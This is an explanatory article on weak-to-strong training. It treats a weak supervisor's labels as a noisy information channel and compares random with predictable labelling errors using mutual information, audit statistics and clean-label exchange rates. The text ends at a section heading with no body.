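# How much a weak supervisor's labels tell a strong student: labels as a noisy channel, and random versus predictable errors

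## Weak supervisors, strong students and noisy channels

In weak-to-strong training, a capable machine-learning model (the strong student) is trained on labels from a less capable source (the weak supervisor), which may be a person or a smaller model. A label is the answer given for an example, such as "correct" or "wrong" for a worked maths solution. Some of the supervisor's labels are wrong, and nobody has marked which ones. The question is how much the student can still learn about the true answers from these labels.

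Weak labels are appealing partly because a clean label, meaning one known to be correct, may take an hour of an expert's time, and for some tasks nobody can supply one. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says developers increasingly have one learned model label data and then train a more capable model on the result.

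### The weak-to-strong experiment

The standard form of the experiment comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023), which used language models of many sizes. The researchers took a small model pretrained on a large body of text and fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on clean labels for a single task. This model, the weak supervisor, then labelled examples it had not trained on, and its predictions, including the wrong ones, became the weak labels. The researchers fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on those weak labels and, for comparison, fine-tuned the same large model separately on clean labels. They scored the supervisor and both versions of the large model against the true answers.

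The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The tasks included 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, which the researchers turned into yes-or-no questions with roughly equal numbers of each answer. They also included chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move, and the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward model, which predicts the response a person would prefer out of several.

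The small model stands in for a human supervisor. Developers steer chat models largely by rewarding the responses that people rate highly, which works as long as the raters can tell good responses from bad. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. A person cannot reliably judge whether such code follows the instructions or is safe to run, so the person is a weak supervisor. An experiment with human supervisors on such tasks can't be scored directly, because nobody has the true answers. If a small model supervises instead, on a task that people have already solved, researchers can score the results against known answers. The experiment is also quick to repeat, because it needs no human labellers.

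The optimistic argument is that a strong student can do better than its weak supervisor because it acquired most of the relevant ability in pretraining, so the weak labels only have to indicate which ability to use. But naive training, which fits the student to the weak labels with an ordinary loss and no correction for errors, rewards it as much for reproducing the supervisor's mistakes as for reproducing the supervisor's correct answers. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data this should end in perfect imitation.

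They also list two flaws in the analogy that could make the results look better than they would be in the real case. First, future models that learn from human text will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, whereas the large models in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting small models. Human errors may therefore be easier for a student to copy than the errors in these tests. Second, pretraining text contains a lot of competent human work on tasks like these (leakage), so the ability may have been unusually easy to bring out. The ease of copying errors matters more for what the labels are worth.

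To measure success, Burns and colleagues use the performance gap recovered (PGR), the student's gain over its supervisor as a share of the gain that clean labels would have brought:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (clean-label student − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, a student trained on its labels answers 75%, and the same large model trained on clean labels answers 80%. The student gained 15 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 75%. A student that scores the same as its supervisor has a PGR of zero, and one that matches the clean-label student has a PGR of 100%. The measure is unstable when the possible gain is small. If training on clean labels would raise the score only two points above the supervisor's, a one-point change in the student's score moves the PGR by 50 percentage points.

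When GPT-4 was the student and its supervisor was at about the level of GPT-2, a much earlier and smaller OpenAI model, naive training typically recovered about half the gap on the language tasks. It usually recovered only around a tenth on the reward-model comparisons, and almost none on chess puzzles with the smallest supervisors. Later methods have improved on naive training, but *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap between students of weak supervisors and models trained on true labels.

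### Shannon's channel

PGR describes the outcome after training. Information theory provides a way to measure the labels themselves, before any student trains on them. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) set out to quantify how much of a message survives a noisy telegraph or telephone line. He set aside the message's meaning, since what matters to the engineer is that the sender selected it from a set of possible messages.

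In the simplest case, a channel takes in a symbol from a fixed list and outputs either the same symbol or a different one. If noise affects each symbol independently, a table of transition probabilities describes the channel completely. The table gives the probability that the receiver gets symbol j when the sender sends symbol i, for every pair i and j.

Shannon measured uncertainty by entropy. If the possible symbols have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

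H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has two. A foregone conclusion has none. Lopsided odds fall in between: if nine answers in ten are correct, the uncertainty about whether any one of them is correct comes to about 0.47 bits, because a reader who guesses "correct" every time will seldom be surprised.

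Seeing the received symbol usually removes some of the uncertainty about what the sender sent. The average amount it removes is the mutual information between input and output. Shannon used the term "rate of transmission", which he calculated as the entropy of the input minus the entropy that remains once the receiver has seen the output. He called this remaining entropy "equivocation".

Shannon's own example shows why counting errors is not enough. A source sends 1,000 binary digits a second, zeros and ones equally often, and noise flips one in a hundred. The channel transmits 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. Shannon then increased the noise until the output had no connection with the input. Half the digits still arrive correct by chance, but the channel transmits no information, and the receiver would do as well by tossing a coin.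 Similarly, if a supervisor answers evenly balanced yes-or-no questions and is right half the time whichever answer is true, the labels carry no information about the true answers.

The missing 81 bits are also the least extra information needed to correct nearly all the label errors. Shannon imagined an observer who sees both what was sent and what arrived, and who sends corrections to the receiver over a second line. The smallest capacity that lets this line fix nearly all the errors equals the equivocation. In labelling, the observer would be an auditor with the answer key.

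The capacity of a noisy channel is the largest mutual information between input and output that any input distribution can achieve. Shannon proved that a sender who transmits at a rate below capacity can make errors as rare as desired by adding the right kind of redundancy to the message. This result applies only partly to labels, because nobody chooses the true answers in a dataset to suit the supervisor's errors, as a sender chooses a code to suit a channel. Capacity is therefore an upper bound on the average information per label, and the actual amount is the mutual information for the dataset's own mix of true answers.

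Redundancy can exist without anyone designing it, though. Shannon's *Mathematical Theory of Communication* notes that a reader can reconstruct English text from context even when a sizable fraction of the letters are wrong. Datasets are redundant in a similar way, because similar examples tend to have similar true answers. A student that trains on thousands of labels can learn the general pattern and let it override an occasional mistake, as long as the mistakes don't form a pattern themselves.

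### Labelling as transmission

In labelling, the true label is the symbol sent, the weak label is the symbol received, and the supervisor is the channel. A confusion matrix for this channel records how often the supervisor gives each label to each true class, in a sample whose true answers are known. Dividing the counts for each true class by their total gives the transition probabilities.

Researchers who study label noise already use this vocabulary. *Confident Learning* (2019) also calls its noise matrix the "Noisy Channel", and *Who Said What* (2017) calculates the mutual information between a noisy label and the truth for images of handwritten digits, assuming the noise is random. In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) treat the whole label-corruption process as a channel. They prove that a noisy label never carries more information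 about the underlying rule than a clean one, and that it carries strictly less unless the channel leaves every class unchanged or only rearranges the class names.

Suppose a supervisor misreads the instructions and marks every correct answer "wrong" and every wrong answer "correct". The error rate (η), the share of labels that are wrong, is 100%. Yet the labels carry as much information as clean labels would, because anyone who knows about the mix-up can reverse them. Shannon called a fixed change like this one "distortion" and reserved "noise" for changes that involve chance. Naive training cannot detect the mix-up, so the student would learn the task backwards. Mutual information measures what a well-informed receiver could extract from the labels, which may be quite different from what an ordinary training run extracts.

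A confusion matrix also records only what share of wrong answers received the label "correct", not which wrong answers they were. Feng and colleagues address this by letting the transition probabilities vary from one input to the next, instead of depending only on the true class as in simpler models.

### Random and predictable errors

Two graders each mark the same 1,000 exam answers, of which 500 are correct and 500 wrong. One of them understands the subject perfectly but has a clumsy hand, and on one answer in five, with no pattern to it, hits the wrong button. The other does not read the answers at all. This grader marks every long answer "correct" and every short one "wrong", and it so happens that 400 of the 500 correct answers are long and 400 of the 500 wrong ones are short. Both graders produce exactly this confusion matrix:

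| True answer | Labelled "correct" | Labelled "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (500) | 400 | 100 |
| Wrong (500) | 100 | 400 |

Each has an error rate of 20% and the same matrix, so the mutual information is also the same, roughly 0.28 bits per label.

The clumsy grader makes random errors, which nothing in an answer helps to predict. The grader who goes by length makes predictable errors, also called systematic errors, which depend on the input in a way the student could learn. If a student trains on the clumsy grader's labels, the rule that best matches new labels from that grader is the truth, which matches 80% of them. If a student trains on the other grader's labels, "long means correct" matches every label, while the truth matches only 80%. Naive training rewards this student for finding the length rule, but the rule scores only 80% on the true answers, the same as the supervisor,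 so the student's PGR is zero.

Feng and colleagues similarly divide inputs into those where the most likely label is still the best answer and those where noise has made another label more likely. Their analysis assumes that the true label is always more likely than any particular wrong one. The clumsy grader satisfies this assumption on every answer, but the other grader violates it on all 200 answers it misjudges, because it never marks a long wrong answer "wrong".

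Whether an error is predictable depends on the student as well as the supervisor. If the student sees only the last line of each exam answer, it can tell little about the answer's length, so errors that follow length may look close to random. If the clumsy grader misclicks more often late in the evening and each answer carries a time stamp, a student could learn when to expect misclicks. Burns and colleagues likewise write that researchers must consider a supervisor's errors in relation to the particular strong model. They also regard the errors of small language models as much harder to deal with than evenly spread noise, because those errors depend on the example. Random errors can also do harm, because a large network can memorise individual misclicks if training goes on long enough, and its accuracy then falls.

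The two graders are a puzzle for anyone who values labels by how many bits of information they carry. They are equally accurate, and their labels carry the same measured information about the truth, yet one can train a student that far outperforms it, while the other may only reproduce its own habit. An employer who saw only their confusion matrices would have no reason to prefer either. Burns and colleagues also found this kind of difference in experiments. When they held accuracy fixed and changed only which labels were wrong, the resulting students differed widely. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) concerns how to choose weak supervisors by what the student inherits from them.

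## Measuring how many bits the labels carry about the truth

Measuring how many bits a supervisor's labels carry about the truth requires some true answers to compare them with. An auditor draws a random sample of the supervisor's labelled examples, gets a clean label for each, enters the results in a confusion matrix, and calculates the number of bits from it.

The sample has to be random because an auditor who checks only easy examples will miss the cases the supervisor finds hard, and the labels will look better than they are. The clean labels also have to come from a source that does not share the supervisor's mistakes. *Who Said What* studied doctors who graded photographs of the retina for diabetic damage. For one of its noise models, it filled in the doctors' confusion matrices by treating their average opinion as the truth. Different doctors agreed on a grade only 55.4% of the time,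 so averaging probably removed much of the individual error. But when most of the doctors make the same mistake, it is recorded in the matrices as a correct answer.

### From counts to bits

Let Y stand for the true label and Ỹ for the weak label. The mutual information is

I(Y;Ỹ) = H(Ỹ) − H(Ỹ|Y)

H(Ỹ) is the entropy of the weak labels, which depends only on how often the supervisor uses each one. H(Ỹ|Y) is the entropy left in the weak label after you know the true answer. To compute it, the auditor takes the entropy of each row of the matrix (one row per true class) and averages them, weighting each row by how often its class occurs. Shannon started from the entropy of the input instead, subtracting H(Y|Ỹ) from H(Y). The result is the same, but H(Ỹ) − H(Ỹ|Y) is easier to compute by hand because the matrix already gives the rows for H(Ỹ|Y).

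The clumsy grader from the previous section marked 500 answers "correct" and 500 "wrong", so H(Ỹ) is one bit. Of the 500 answers that really were correct, 80% got the label "correct" and 20% got "wrong". The entropy of that row is

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits

and the other row has the same entropy. The labels therefore carry 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits each.

The auditor then divides this figure by H(Y), the entropy of the true labels, to get the weak label's information as a share of a clean label's. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, H(Y) is one bit, so the clumsy grader's share is 27.8%. In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) compute this ratio from a validation confusion matrix and use it to predict how many clean labels a weak label can replace. The next section examines that conversion.

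### Balanced yes-or-no tasks

The same calculation gives the following figures for a task where half the true answers are "correct" and half are "wrong".

| Supervisor | Entropy of the labels | Entropy left for someone who knows the truth | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, errors split evenly | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 80% accurate, errors split evenly | 1 | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| 60% accurate, errors split evenly | 1 | 0.971 | 0.029 |
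| 80% accurate, all errors on one class | 0.881 | 0.485 | 0.396 |

As a supervisor's accuracy falls toward chance, the information in its labels falls much faster. A supervisor that is right 90% of the time beats a coin flip by 40 points, four times the lead of one that is right 60% of the time, but its labels carry about 18 times as many bits. Xu and colleagues give an approximation for error rates η near one half, which in bits is about 0.72 × (1 − 2η)². Halving a small lead over chance therefore cuts the information to about a quarter.

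The last row of the table describes a lenient grader who passes all 500 correct answers and also passes 200 of the 500 wrong ones. This grader labels 70% of the answers "correct", so the labels have an entropy of 0.881 bits. Once we know an answer is correct, its label is certain and the entropy is zero. For a wrong answer the split is 60/40, with an entropy of 0.971 bits, and since wrong answers make up half the set, the average is 0.485. Subtracting this average from 0.881 gives 0.396 bits, over 40% more than the clumsy grader's labels carry at the same accuracy. The extra information comes from the lenient grader's 300 "wrong" labels, which are all accurate, whereas the clumsy grader's labels are all equally likely to be mistaken.

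### High accuracy with no information

Suppose now that only 5% of the answers are wrong, and a supervisor marks every answer "correct". Its accuracy is 95%, but its labels never vary, so H(Ỹ) and H(Ỹ|Y) are both zero and the labels carry zero bits about the truth.

The clumsy grader would still be only 80% accurate on these answers, but would do better by this measure. It would mark 23% of the answers "wrong" (four fifths of the wrong answers plus a fifth of the correct ones), which gives the labels an entropy of 0.778 bits. The rows of the matrix are unchanged, so we again subtract 0.722 bits, which leaves 0.056. This is about a fifth of the 0.286 bits a clean label would provide here, and much less than the 0.278 bits the same grader provides on balanced answers. A figure from one dataset therefore doesn't apply to another with a different mix of true answers. If the supervisor makes errors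 at the same rates in both datasets, the auditor can reuse the rows but has to repeat the calculation.

Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno (2014), in *100% Classification Accuracy Considered Harmful*, studied this mismatch more generally. They plotted confusion matrices for two, three and four classes. At every accuracy level they fixed, some of the matrices transmitted little or no information.

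Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno also reanalysed a competition in which entrants had to tell from recordings of brain activity which of five kinds of video a person was watching. The winner was 68.0% accurate and carried about 0.95 bits, according to their table, while an entry with 62.2% accuracy carried about 1.03 bits. Three kinds of video were short clips and two were long, and the more informative entry was better at telling short from long, even though it confused the short ones with each other. They prefer information as a measure only where the number of errors is not what matters most. For a system that makes final decisions, the winner on accuracy may well have been the right choice.

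### Why small audits read high

The calculations above treat the counts as exact probabilities, but an audit of 100 or 200 labels gives only estimates. If the auditor puts the observed proportions straight into the formula (the plug-in estimate), the result is too high on average. For example, if a supervisor tosses a coin for every label, the true mutual information is zero, but in any one sample heads will usually fall on correct answers slightly more or less often than on wrong ones. Either imbalance makes the estimate positive, and because the formula never gives a negative number, no underestimates offset these overestimates.

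Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the size of the error. With r true classes, s possible labels and n audited examples, the plug-in estimate is too high by about

(r − 1)(s − 1) / (2n)

This is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. It follows from writing mutual information as the entropy of Y plus the entropy of Ỹ, minus the entropy of the pair. A plug-in entropy with m possible outcomes is too low by about (m − 1)/(2n), which is the basis of the Miller-Madow correction. The pair has rs possible outcomes, more than either label alone, so its entropy is the most underestimated of the three. Because the formula subtracts that entropy, the total is too high. The corrected estimate is the plug-in estimate minus the expression above.

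For a yes-or-no task with n audited labels, the bias is only about 0.72/n bits. With 100 labels that is 0.007 bits, which hardly matters for the clumsy grader but is a quarter of the information a label from a supervisor with 60% accuracy provides. With more classes, the bias can be as large as the quantity being measured. For the handwritten digits in *Who Said What*, a supervisor that is right only 20% of the time and errs at random provides 0.044 nats per label, out of a possible 2.3. An audit of 1,000 such labels would overestimate this by about 0.04 nats, so the labels would appear to carry nearly twice as much information as they do.

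Bâ recommends the correction for samples of up to 200 and considers either version acceptable from 500. That advice suits the small tables in Bâ's simulations, the largest of which is three by four. In the digits example, which has ten classes, the correction still matters a great deal at a sample size of 1,000. Calculating the bias for the specific table and comparing it with the estimate is safer.

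The bootstrap is an alternative that needs no formula for the bias. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (DeDeo, Hawkins and colleagues, 2013) describes the method for entropy and related quantities. The auditor draws many new samples of the same size from the original sample, with replacement, and computes the mutual information of each. On average, these new estimates should exceed the original estimate by about as much as the original exceeds the truth, so the auditor subtracts that excess from the original. The spread of the new estimates gives an error range. DeDeo and colleagues recommend the method when there are at least as many observations as cells in the table. That means four for a yes-or-no task and 100 for ten classes, though an audit that small would leave a very wide error range.

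### Putting an interval on the figure

Bâ proves that the usual large-sample confidence interval remains valid after the correction. The correction moves the interval down without widening it. The interval's width depends on how much each label's contribution to the average varies. For the clumsy grader, a right label contributes log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.678 bits and a wrong one contributes log₂(0.2/0.5) = −1.322 bits. The average is 0.278 bits and the standard deviation is 0.8 bits, so the standard error for n labels is 0.8/√n bits.

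If an audit of 200 labels finds exactly this pattern, the corrected estimate is 0.274 bits, with a 95% interval from about 0.16 to 0.39. The bias here is less than 0.004 bits. For yes-or-no tasks, then, the main problem with a small audit is imprecision, which no correction can fix. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many clean labels.

The interval is unreliable when the labels carry almost no information. For a supervisor that is right on 60% of 200 balanced answers, it would run from about −0.01 to 0.07 bits, even though the true value can't be negative. To check whether the labels carry any information, Bâ uses a test that goes back to the statistician Samuel Wilks. The auditor multiplies the plug-in estimate, in nats, by 2n and compares the result with a chi-square distribution, which describes how large the result tends to be by chance when the labels carry no information.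 On a yes-or-no task, such labels would give a result above 3.84 about 5% of the time. The supervisor with 60% accuracy gets about 8 on 200 answers, so its labels almost certainly carry some information. On 100 answers, the same accuracy gives about 4, which is just above the threshold.

### When the supervisor gives probabilities

A model usually computes a probability before it labels an answer "correct." A hard label records only the final verdict, so it is the same whether the supervisor was 95% or 65% sure. Using the probability itself as the label (a soft label) can preserve a lot of information.

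Suppose a supervisor is 80% accurate overall on a balanced task. On half of the answers it reports 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time. On the other half it reports 65% confidence and is right 65% of the time. If its errors are evenly split between the classes, its hard labels carry 0.278 bits each when the confidence is ignored. The 95% labels carry 0.714 bits each and the 65% labels carry 0.066, so a student who also sees the confidence gets an average of 0.390 bits per label. The supervisor makes the same number of mistakes in both cases, and the extra information comes from knowing which labels are less reliable.

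*On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (2022) compares how much hard and soft labels from human supervisors reveal about the way people represent the examples. It finds that soft labels reveal considerably more but cost more to collect. Cheaper additions to hard labels may capture some of the benefit. According to *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025), the extra information only needs to concern the classes the supervisor did not choose, as when a labeller writes "3, but possibly an 8".

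Mutual information does not depend on whether the supervisor's probabilities are accurate. If a supervisor is right 80% of the time when it reports 95%, a receiver with the confusion matrix can read "95%" as 80%. A naively trained student has no such matrix and learns from the 95% as reported. Xu and colleagues tried soft labels from a vision-language model (one trained to match images with text) on photographs of skin lesions. The soft labels did not improve on hard labels with any of the six sizes of clean-label set they tested, which they attribute to the model's poorly calibrated probabilities.

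To measure soft labels, an auditor can sort the probabilities into bands and treat each band as a separate label. More bands preserve more detail but also increase the bias. With ten bands and two true classes, the bias is nine times what it is for hard labels. Some estimators avoid bands by using the distances between neighbouring data points. The bootstrap can fail badly with these estimators because resampling creates exact duplicates that look like fine detail. In a test with 200 data points, *A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability* (2022) found that one such estimator returned about four times the true value.

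### The ceiling on a class label

A label that names one of K classes can carry at most log₂ K bits. For a yes-or-no label the limit is one bit, however long an expert spent deciding on it. Ten classes raise the limit to 3.32 bits, which is one reason accuracy figures from different tasks are hard to compare. A supervisor that is 80% accurate on ten equally common classes, with random errors, provides 1.97 bits per label, about seven times as many as it would at the same accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no task.

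*Who Said What* tests whether finer labels help in practice. Doctors had graded the retinal photographs on a five-point scale, and the task was to identify patients at or above the middle grade. A network trained on the yes-or-no version of the grades misclassified 11.27% of the test images. Training on all five grades reduced the error to 9.92% on the same yes-or-no question. Given the training set's mix of grades, the five-point labels have an entropy of about 1.8 bits and the yes-or-no labels about 0.8, so the network had more to learn from each photograph.

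### Labels that are reliably wrong

The supervisor that misread its instructions and reversed every label provides one full bit per label, the maximum for a yes-or-no task, at 0% accuracy. It gives the label "correct" half the time, so H(Ỹ) is one bit, and someone who knows the true answer can predict its label perfectly, so H(Ỹ|Y) is zero. The measure doesn't depend on which name goes with which class. Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno regard this as an advantage, because it helps to reveal when a classifier has found the right groups but attached the wrong names. But it also means that the measure doesn't show that a naively trained student would learn the task backwards.

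Something close to this happened in an experiment on chest X-rays by Xu and colleagues. A vision-language model judged only whether each X-ray looked abnormal, and the researchers used that judgement for all 15 of the dataset's labels. The label "No Finding" applies to patients with nothing wrong, so for this label the judgement was reversed. The student trained on 50 clean examples and 50,000 weakly labelled ones. When then given one X-ray with "No Finding" and one without, it gave the first a higher "No Finding" score only 28.4% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and reversing the student's scores would raise the figure to 71.6%. The average across all 15 labels had improved, which would have hidden the problem, but a confusion matrix for each label would have revealed it.

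### An average over all inputs

Mutual information computed from a single confusion matrix is an average over the whole dataset, and it may be too low or too high for a receiver who can see the examples. Suppose a supervisor is always right on the easy half of a balanced binary task and guesses at random on the hard half. Its overall accuracy is 75%, and the mutual information computed from the matrix is 0.189 bits per label. But a receiver who can tell easy examples from hard ones gets one bit from each label on an easy example and nothing from the others, an average of 0.5 bits per label.

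By contrast, the matrix for the grader who goes by length gives 0.278 bits, but the labels add nothing for anyone who can see an answer's length. This grader labels every long answer "correct" and every short answer "incorrect", so the mutual information between label and truth is zero within each group.

An auditor who suspects that a particular feature matters can estimate the conditional mutual information by splitting the sample by that feature, computing the information within each group, and averaging the results weighted by group size. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) notes that the plug-in estimate is again too high on average in large samples, and each additional group increases the bias. Splitting 200 yes-or-no labels into 20 groups would produce a bias of roughly 0.07 bits, more than twice the information that a supervisor with 60% accuracy provides. The auditor also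 has to think of the right feature. Someone who split the answers by subject but not by length might not notice anything odd about the length grader.

### The data processing inequality

Given a set of weak labels, it is natural to ask whether some clever processing could improve them. A theorem called the data processing inequality sets a limit. If Z is anything computed from the weak labels alone, with or without added randomness, then

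I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;Ỹ)

This is because Z depends on the truth only through Ỹ. Copying every label ten times, re-encoding the labels or smoothing them adds no information about the truth. Processing that can be undone, such as swapping the class names, keeps all the information, but processing that merges different labels usually loses some. In the earlier example, rounding the probabilities to hard labels reduced the information from 0.390 bits to 0.278, and no later step that uses only the hard labels can recover the difference.

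Accuracy has no such limit. Swapping the names on the reversed labels raises their accuracy from 0% to 100%, but they carry one bit both before and after the swap. DeDeo and colleagues cite the inequality as a reason to prefer mutual information to measures such as the correlation coefficient.

Discarding doubtful labels can raise the average information per label without raising the total. On images of lymph-node tissue, Xu and colleagues kept only the labels for which the vision-language model's probabilities passed a confidence threshold. About 51% of the images remained, and their labels were 83.6% accurate, compared with 72.8% for the full set. But the filter relied on the probabilities, which contain information that the hard labels lack, and a higher average doesn't imply a higher total. If the supervisor with two confidence levels keeps only its confident half, the average rises from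 0.390 to 0.714 bits per label, but this is only 0.357 bits per original answer, slightly less than before filtering.

A student can outperform its supervisor without violating the inequality, because it also draws on the examples and its pretraining. A method for repairing weak labels likewise needs a source of information besides the labels, such as the examples, a second supervisor or some clean labels.

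## Converting noisy labels into clean ones when the errors are random

On balanced answers, each of the clumsy grader's labels carries 0.278 bits, while a clean label carries one bit. This suggests that 10,000 of the grader's labels should train a student about as well as 2,780 clean ones. When the errors are random, this conversion is close enough to be useful because the errors cancel out over many examples. It becomes unreliable when the student has few labels or the error rate is very high.

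### Why random errors cancel

Suppose 100 correct answers look so alike that the student has to give them all the same label. A grader that errs at random 20% of the time marks about 80 of them "correct" and 20 "wrong", which gives the true label a lead of about 60. At an error rate of η, the lead is about 1 − 2η of the labels, so in a large enough group the most common label is the true one whenever η is below 50%.

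Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, applied this reasoning to whole rules. In their model, a reliable process draws the examples, and a separate process reverses each true label with probability η, independently of everything else. Take a rule that gives the wrong answer on a share d of examples. It disagrees with the noisy label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or when the rule is right and the label wrong. The total is

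d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

The true rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with a share η of the labels. Any other rule disagrees with more, as long as η is below one half. The true rule disagrees with 20% of the clumsy grader's labels, and a rule that is wrong on a tenth of the answers disagrees with 26%. Given enough labels, a student that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements will pick the true one, even if it doesn't know η.

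Few students can represent the true rule exactly, so the ranking of imperfect rules also matters. A rule's disagreement with the noisy labels rises linearly with d, so ranking rules by this disagreement gives the same order as ranking them with clean labels. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives this as the reason that choosing the rule with the fewest training errors still works under random noise.

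Rules can be ranked in the wrong order if one class has more label errors than the other. Suppose the lenient grader from the previous section passes all 500 correct answers and a random 40% of the 500 wrong ones. One rule's only mistakes are accepting 50 wrong answers, and another's are rejecting 20 correct ones. The first disagrees with the grader's labels about 10 more times than the true rule does, and the second 20 more times. A student would therefore prefer the first rule to the second, even though it makes more mistakes, but would still prefer the true rule to both.

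Random errors also lower the student's confidence. If it learns to predict the clumsy grader's labels as well as possible, it will assign only 80% probability even to answers that are certainly correct. Its top choice is right, but anyone who reads its probabilities as the chance of being right will underestimate its accuracy.

### More than two classes

With K classes, wrong labels can outnumber right ones and still cancel. If errors fall evenly on the K − 1 wrong classes, each of those classes receives a share η/(K − 1) of the labels. The right label is the most frequent as long as

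1 − η > η / (K − 1), which simplifies to η < 1 − 1/K

With ten classes and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, the right class remains the most common label as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong. When 80% are wrong, for example, the right class gets 20% of the labels and each wrong class gets about 8.9%.

A student can learn the true classes even when some errors are more common than others, as long as the right label is more frequent than any single wrong one in every row of the confusion matrix. Giving the true class for every input then agrees with the labels more often than any other rule. For example, if images of the digit 4 receive the label "4" 30% of the time and "9" 25% of the time, a student with enough data will learn to recognise a 4. If "9" rises to 35% while "4" stays at 30%, the student will learn to call every 4 a 9.

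Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested this condition on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network on 20 noisy labels for every clean one and gradually concentrated the errors on particular wrong digits. Accuracy stayed close to its level with evenly spread errors until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. Accuracy changed little when the errors favoured digits that look alike. In all these runs the noise depended only on the digit, so the student could not predict which images of that digit had wrong labels.

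### Students that far outperform their labels

In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan, Dai and Hinton used the same digits to measure how far a student can surpass a supervisor that makes random errors. They corrupted each label once, before training began. If they had drawn a new random label each time the network saw an image, the network could have averaged out the errors using that image's labels alone.

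A small network trained on clean labels misclassified 1.01% of the test images. When the researchers replaced half the labels with different digits, the test error rose only to 2.29%. When they replaced 80%, it rose to 8.23%, so the network classified almost 92% of the test images correctly although only 20% of its training labels were correct. The PGR was about 97% with half the labels replaced and about 91% with 80% replaced. At higher rates of corruption the network eventually failed, as the 90% limit for ten classes implies it must.

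The researchers then asked how many clean labels the noisy ones were worth. With 80% of the labels wrong and the errors evenly spread, each label carries the 0.044 nats mentioned in the previous section, out of a possible ln 10, or about 2.3. The calculation is

I(Y;Ỹ) = ln 10 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.8 ln(0.8/9) ≈ 0.044

The researchers therefore predicted that 60,000 noisy labels would be equivalent to about 1,148 clean ones (60,000 × 0.044/2.3). In practice about 1,000 clean labels gave a similar test error.

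The agreement is good, though the number of noisy labels is slightly unclear. The calculation uses 60,000, but the paper describes training on 50,000 images and keeping the other 10,000 for tuning. With 50,000 labels the prediction is about 957, which is also close to the rounded figure of 1,000. A bigger limitation is that the paper reports this comparison for only one error rate, so it gives no result to check the formula against at other rates. For example, with half the labels corrupted, the formula makes each one worth about 22% of a clean label, so 50,000 of them should equal roughly 11,000 clean labels.

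### Two exchange rates

The calculation in *Who Said What* is an instance of a general formula for the exchange rate (λ), the number of clean labels that one weak label is worth for training:

λ = I(Y;Ỹ) / H(Y)

Xu and colleagues restate this conversion as part of a larger prediction. They assume that the student's error falls as a power of the number of clean labels, and that weak labels with independent errors each count as λ clean ones. Then n clean labels and m weak ones have the same effect as n + λm clean labels.

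An older exchange rate between noisy and clean labels, (1 − 2η)², comes from the theory of learning from noisy labels and follows from Angluin and Laird's formula for disagreement. If a rule's error rate exceeds ε, the largest we will accept, the rule disagrees with the labels more often than the true rule does, by at least ε(1 − 2η). The student estimates these disagreement rates from a sample, and the random variation in its estimates shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of labels needed to detect it, so the number needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)².

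Angluin and Laird illustrate their definitions with a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching travellers. The official wants to be 98% sure of finding a rule that is right at least 80% of the time. Suppose there are 1,024 candidate rules. If every search gives a reliable answer, 55 travellers are enough, because the official can discard a rule as soon as it makes one mistake. If 20% of the results are wrong at random, even the true rule will seem to make mistakes, so the official has to count how often each rule disagrees with the results. Angluin and Laird's method of proof then requires about 1,600 travellers.

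Most of that increase comes from the switch to counting. With no errors, the same proof would require about 580 labels, and dividing that by 0.36 gives about 1,600. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) states a sharper bound, in which the numbers of noisy and clean labels required differ, ignoring constants, only by the factor (1 − 2η)².

For balanced yes-or-no tasks with evenly split errors, the two exchange rates compare as follows.

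| Share of labels that are wrong | λ | (1 − 2η)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.919 | 0.960 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 0.640 |
| 20% | 0.278 | 0.360 |
| 30% | 0.119 | 0.160 |
| 40% | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| 45% | 0.007 | 0.010 |

For the clumsy grader, 10,000 labels are worth 2,780 clean ones by the first measure and 3,600 by the second. The first measure, λ, is the share of the uncertainty about an answer that its label removes. Even a few errors reduce it substantially, as in Shannon's example of flipped digits. The second, the squared factor, instead describes how hard it is to tell the true rule from a bad one by counting disagreements. Its proof makes the same allowance for random variation at every error rate. The factor comes from a guarantee about how many labels are enough, and a student may need far fewer in practice.

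Near 50% error, the two measures fall at the same rate, but λ stays more than a quarter lower. Xu and colleagues describe the two as matching there, and credit the squared factor to Natarajan and colleagues (2013).

### Why λ is only a heuristic

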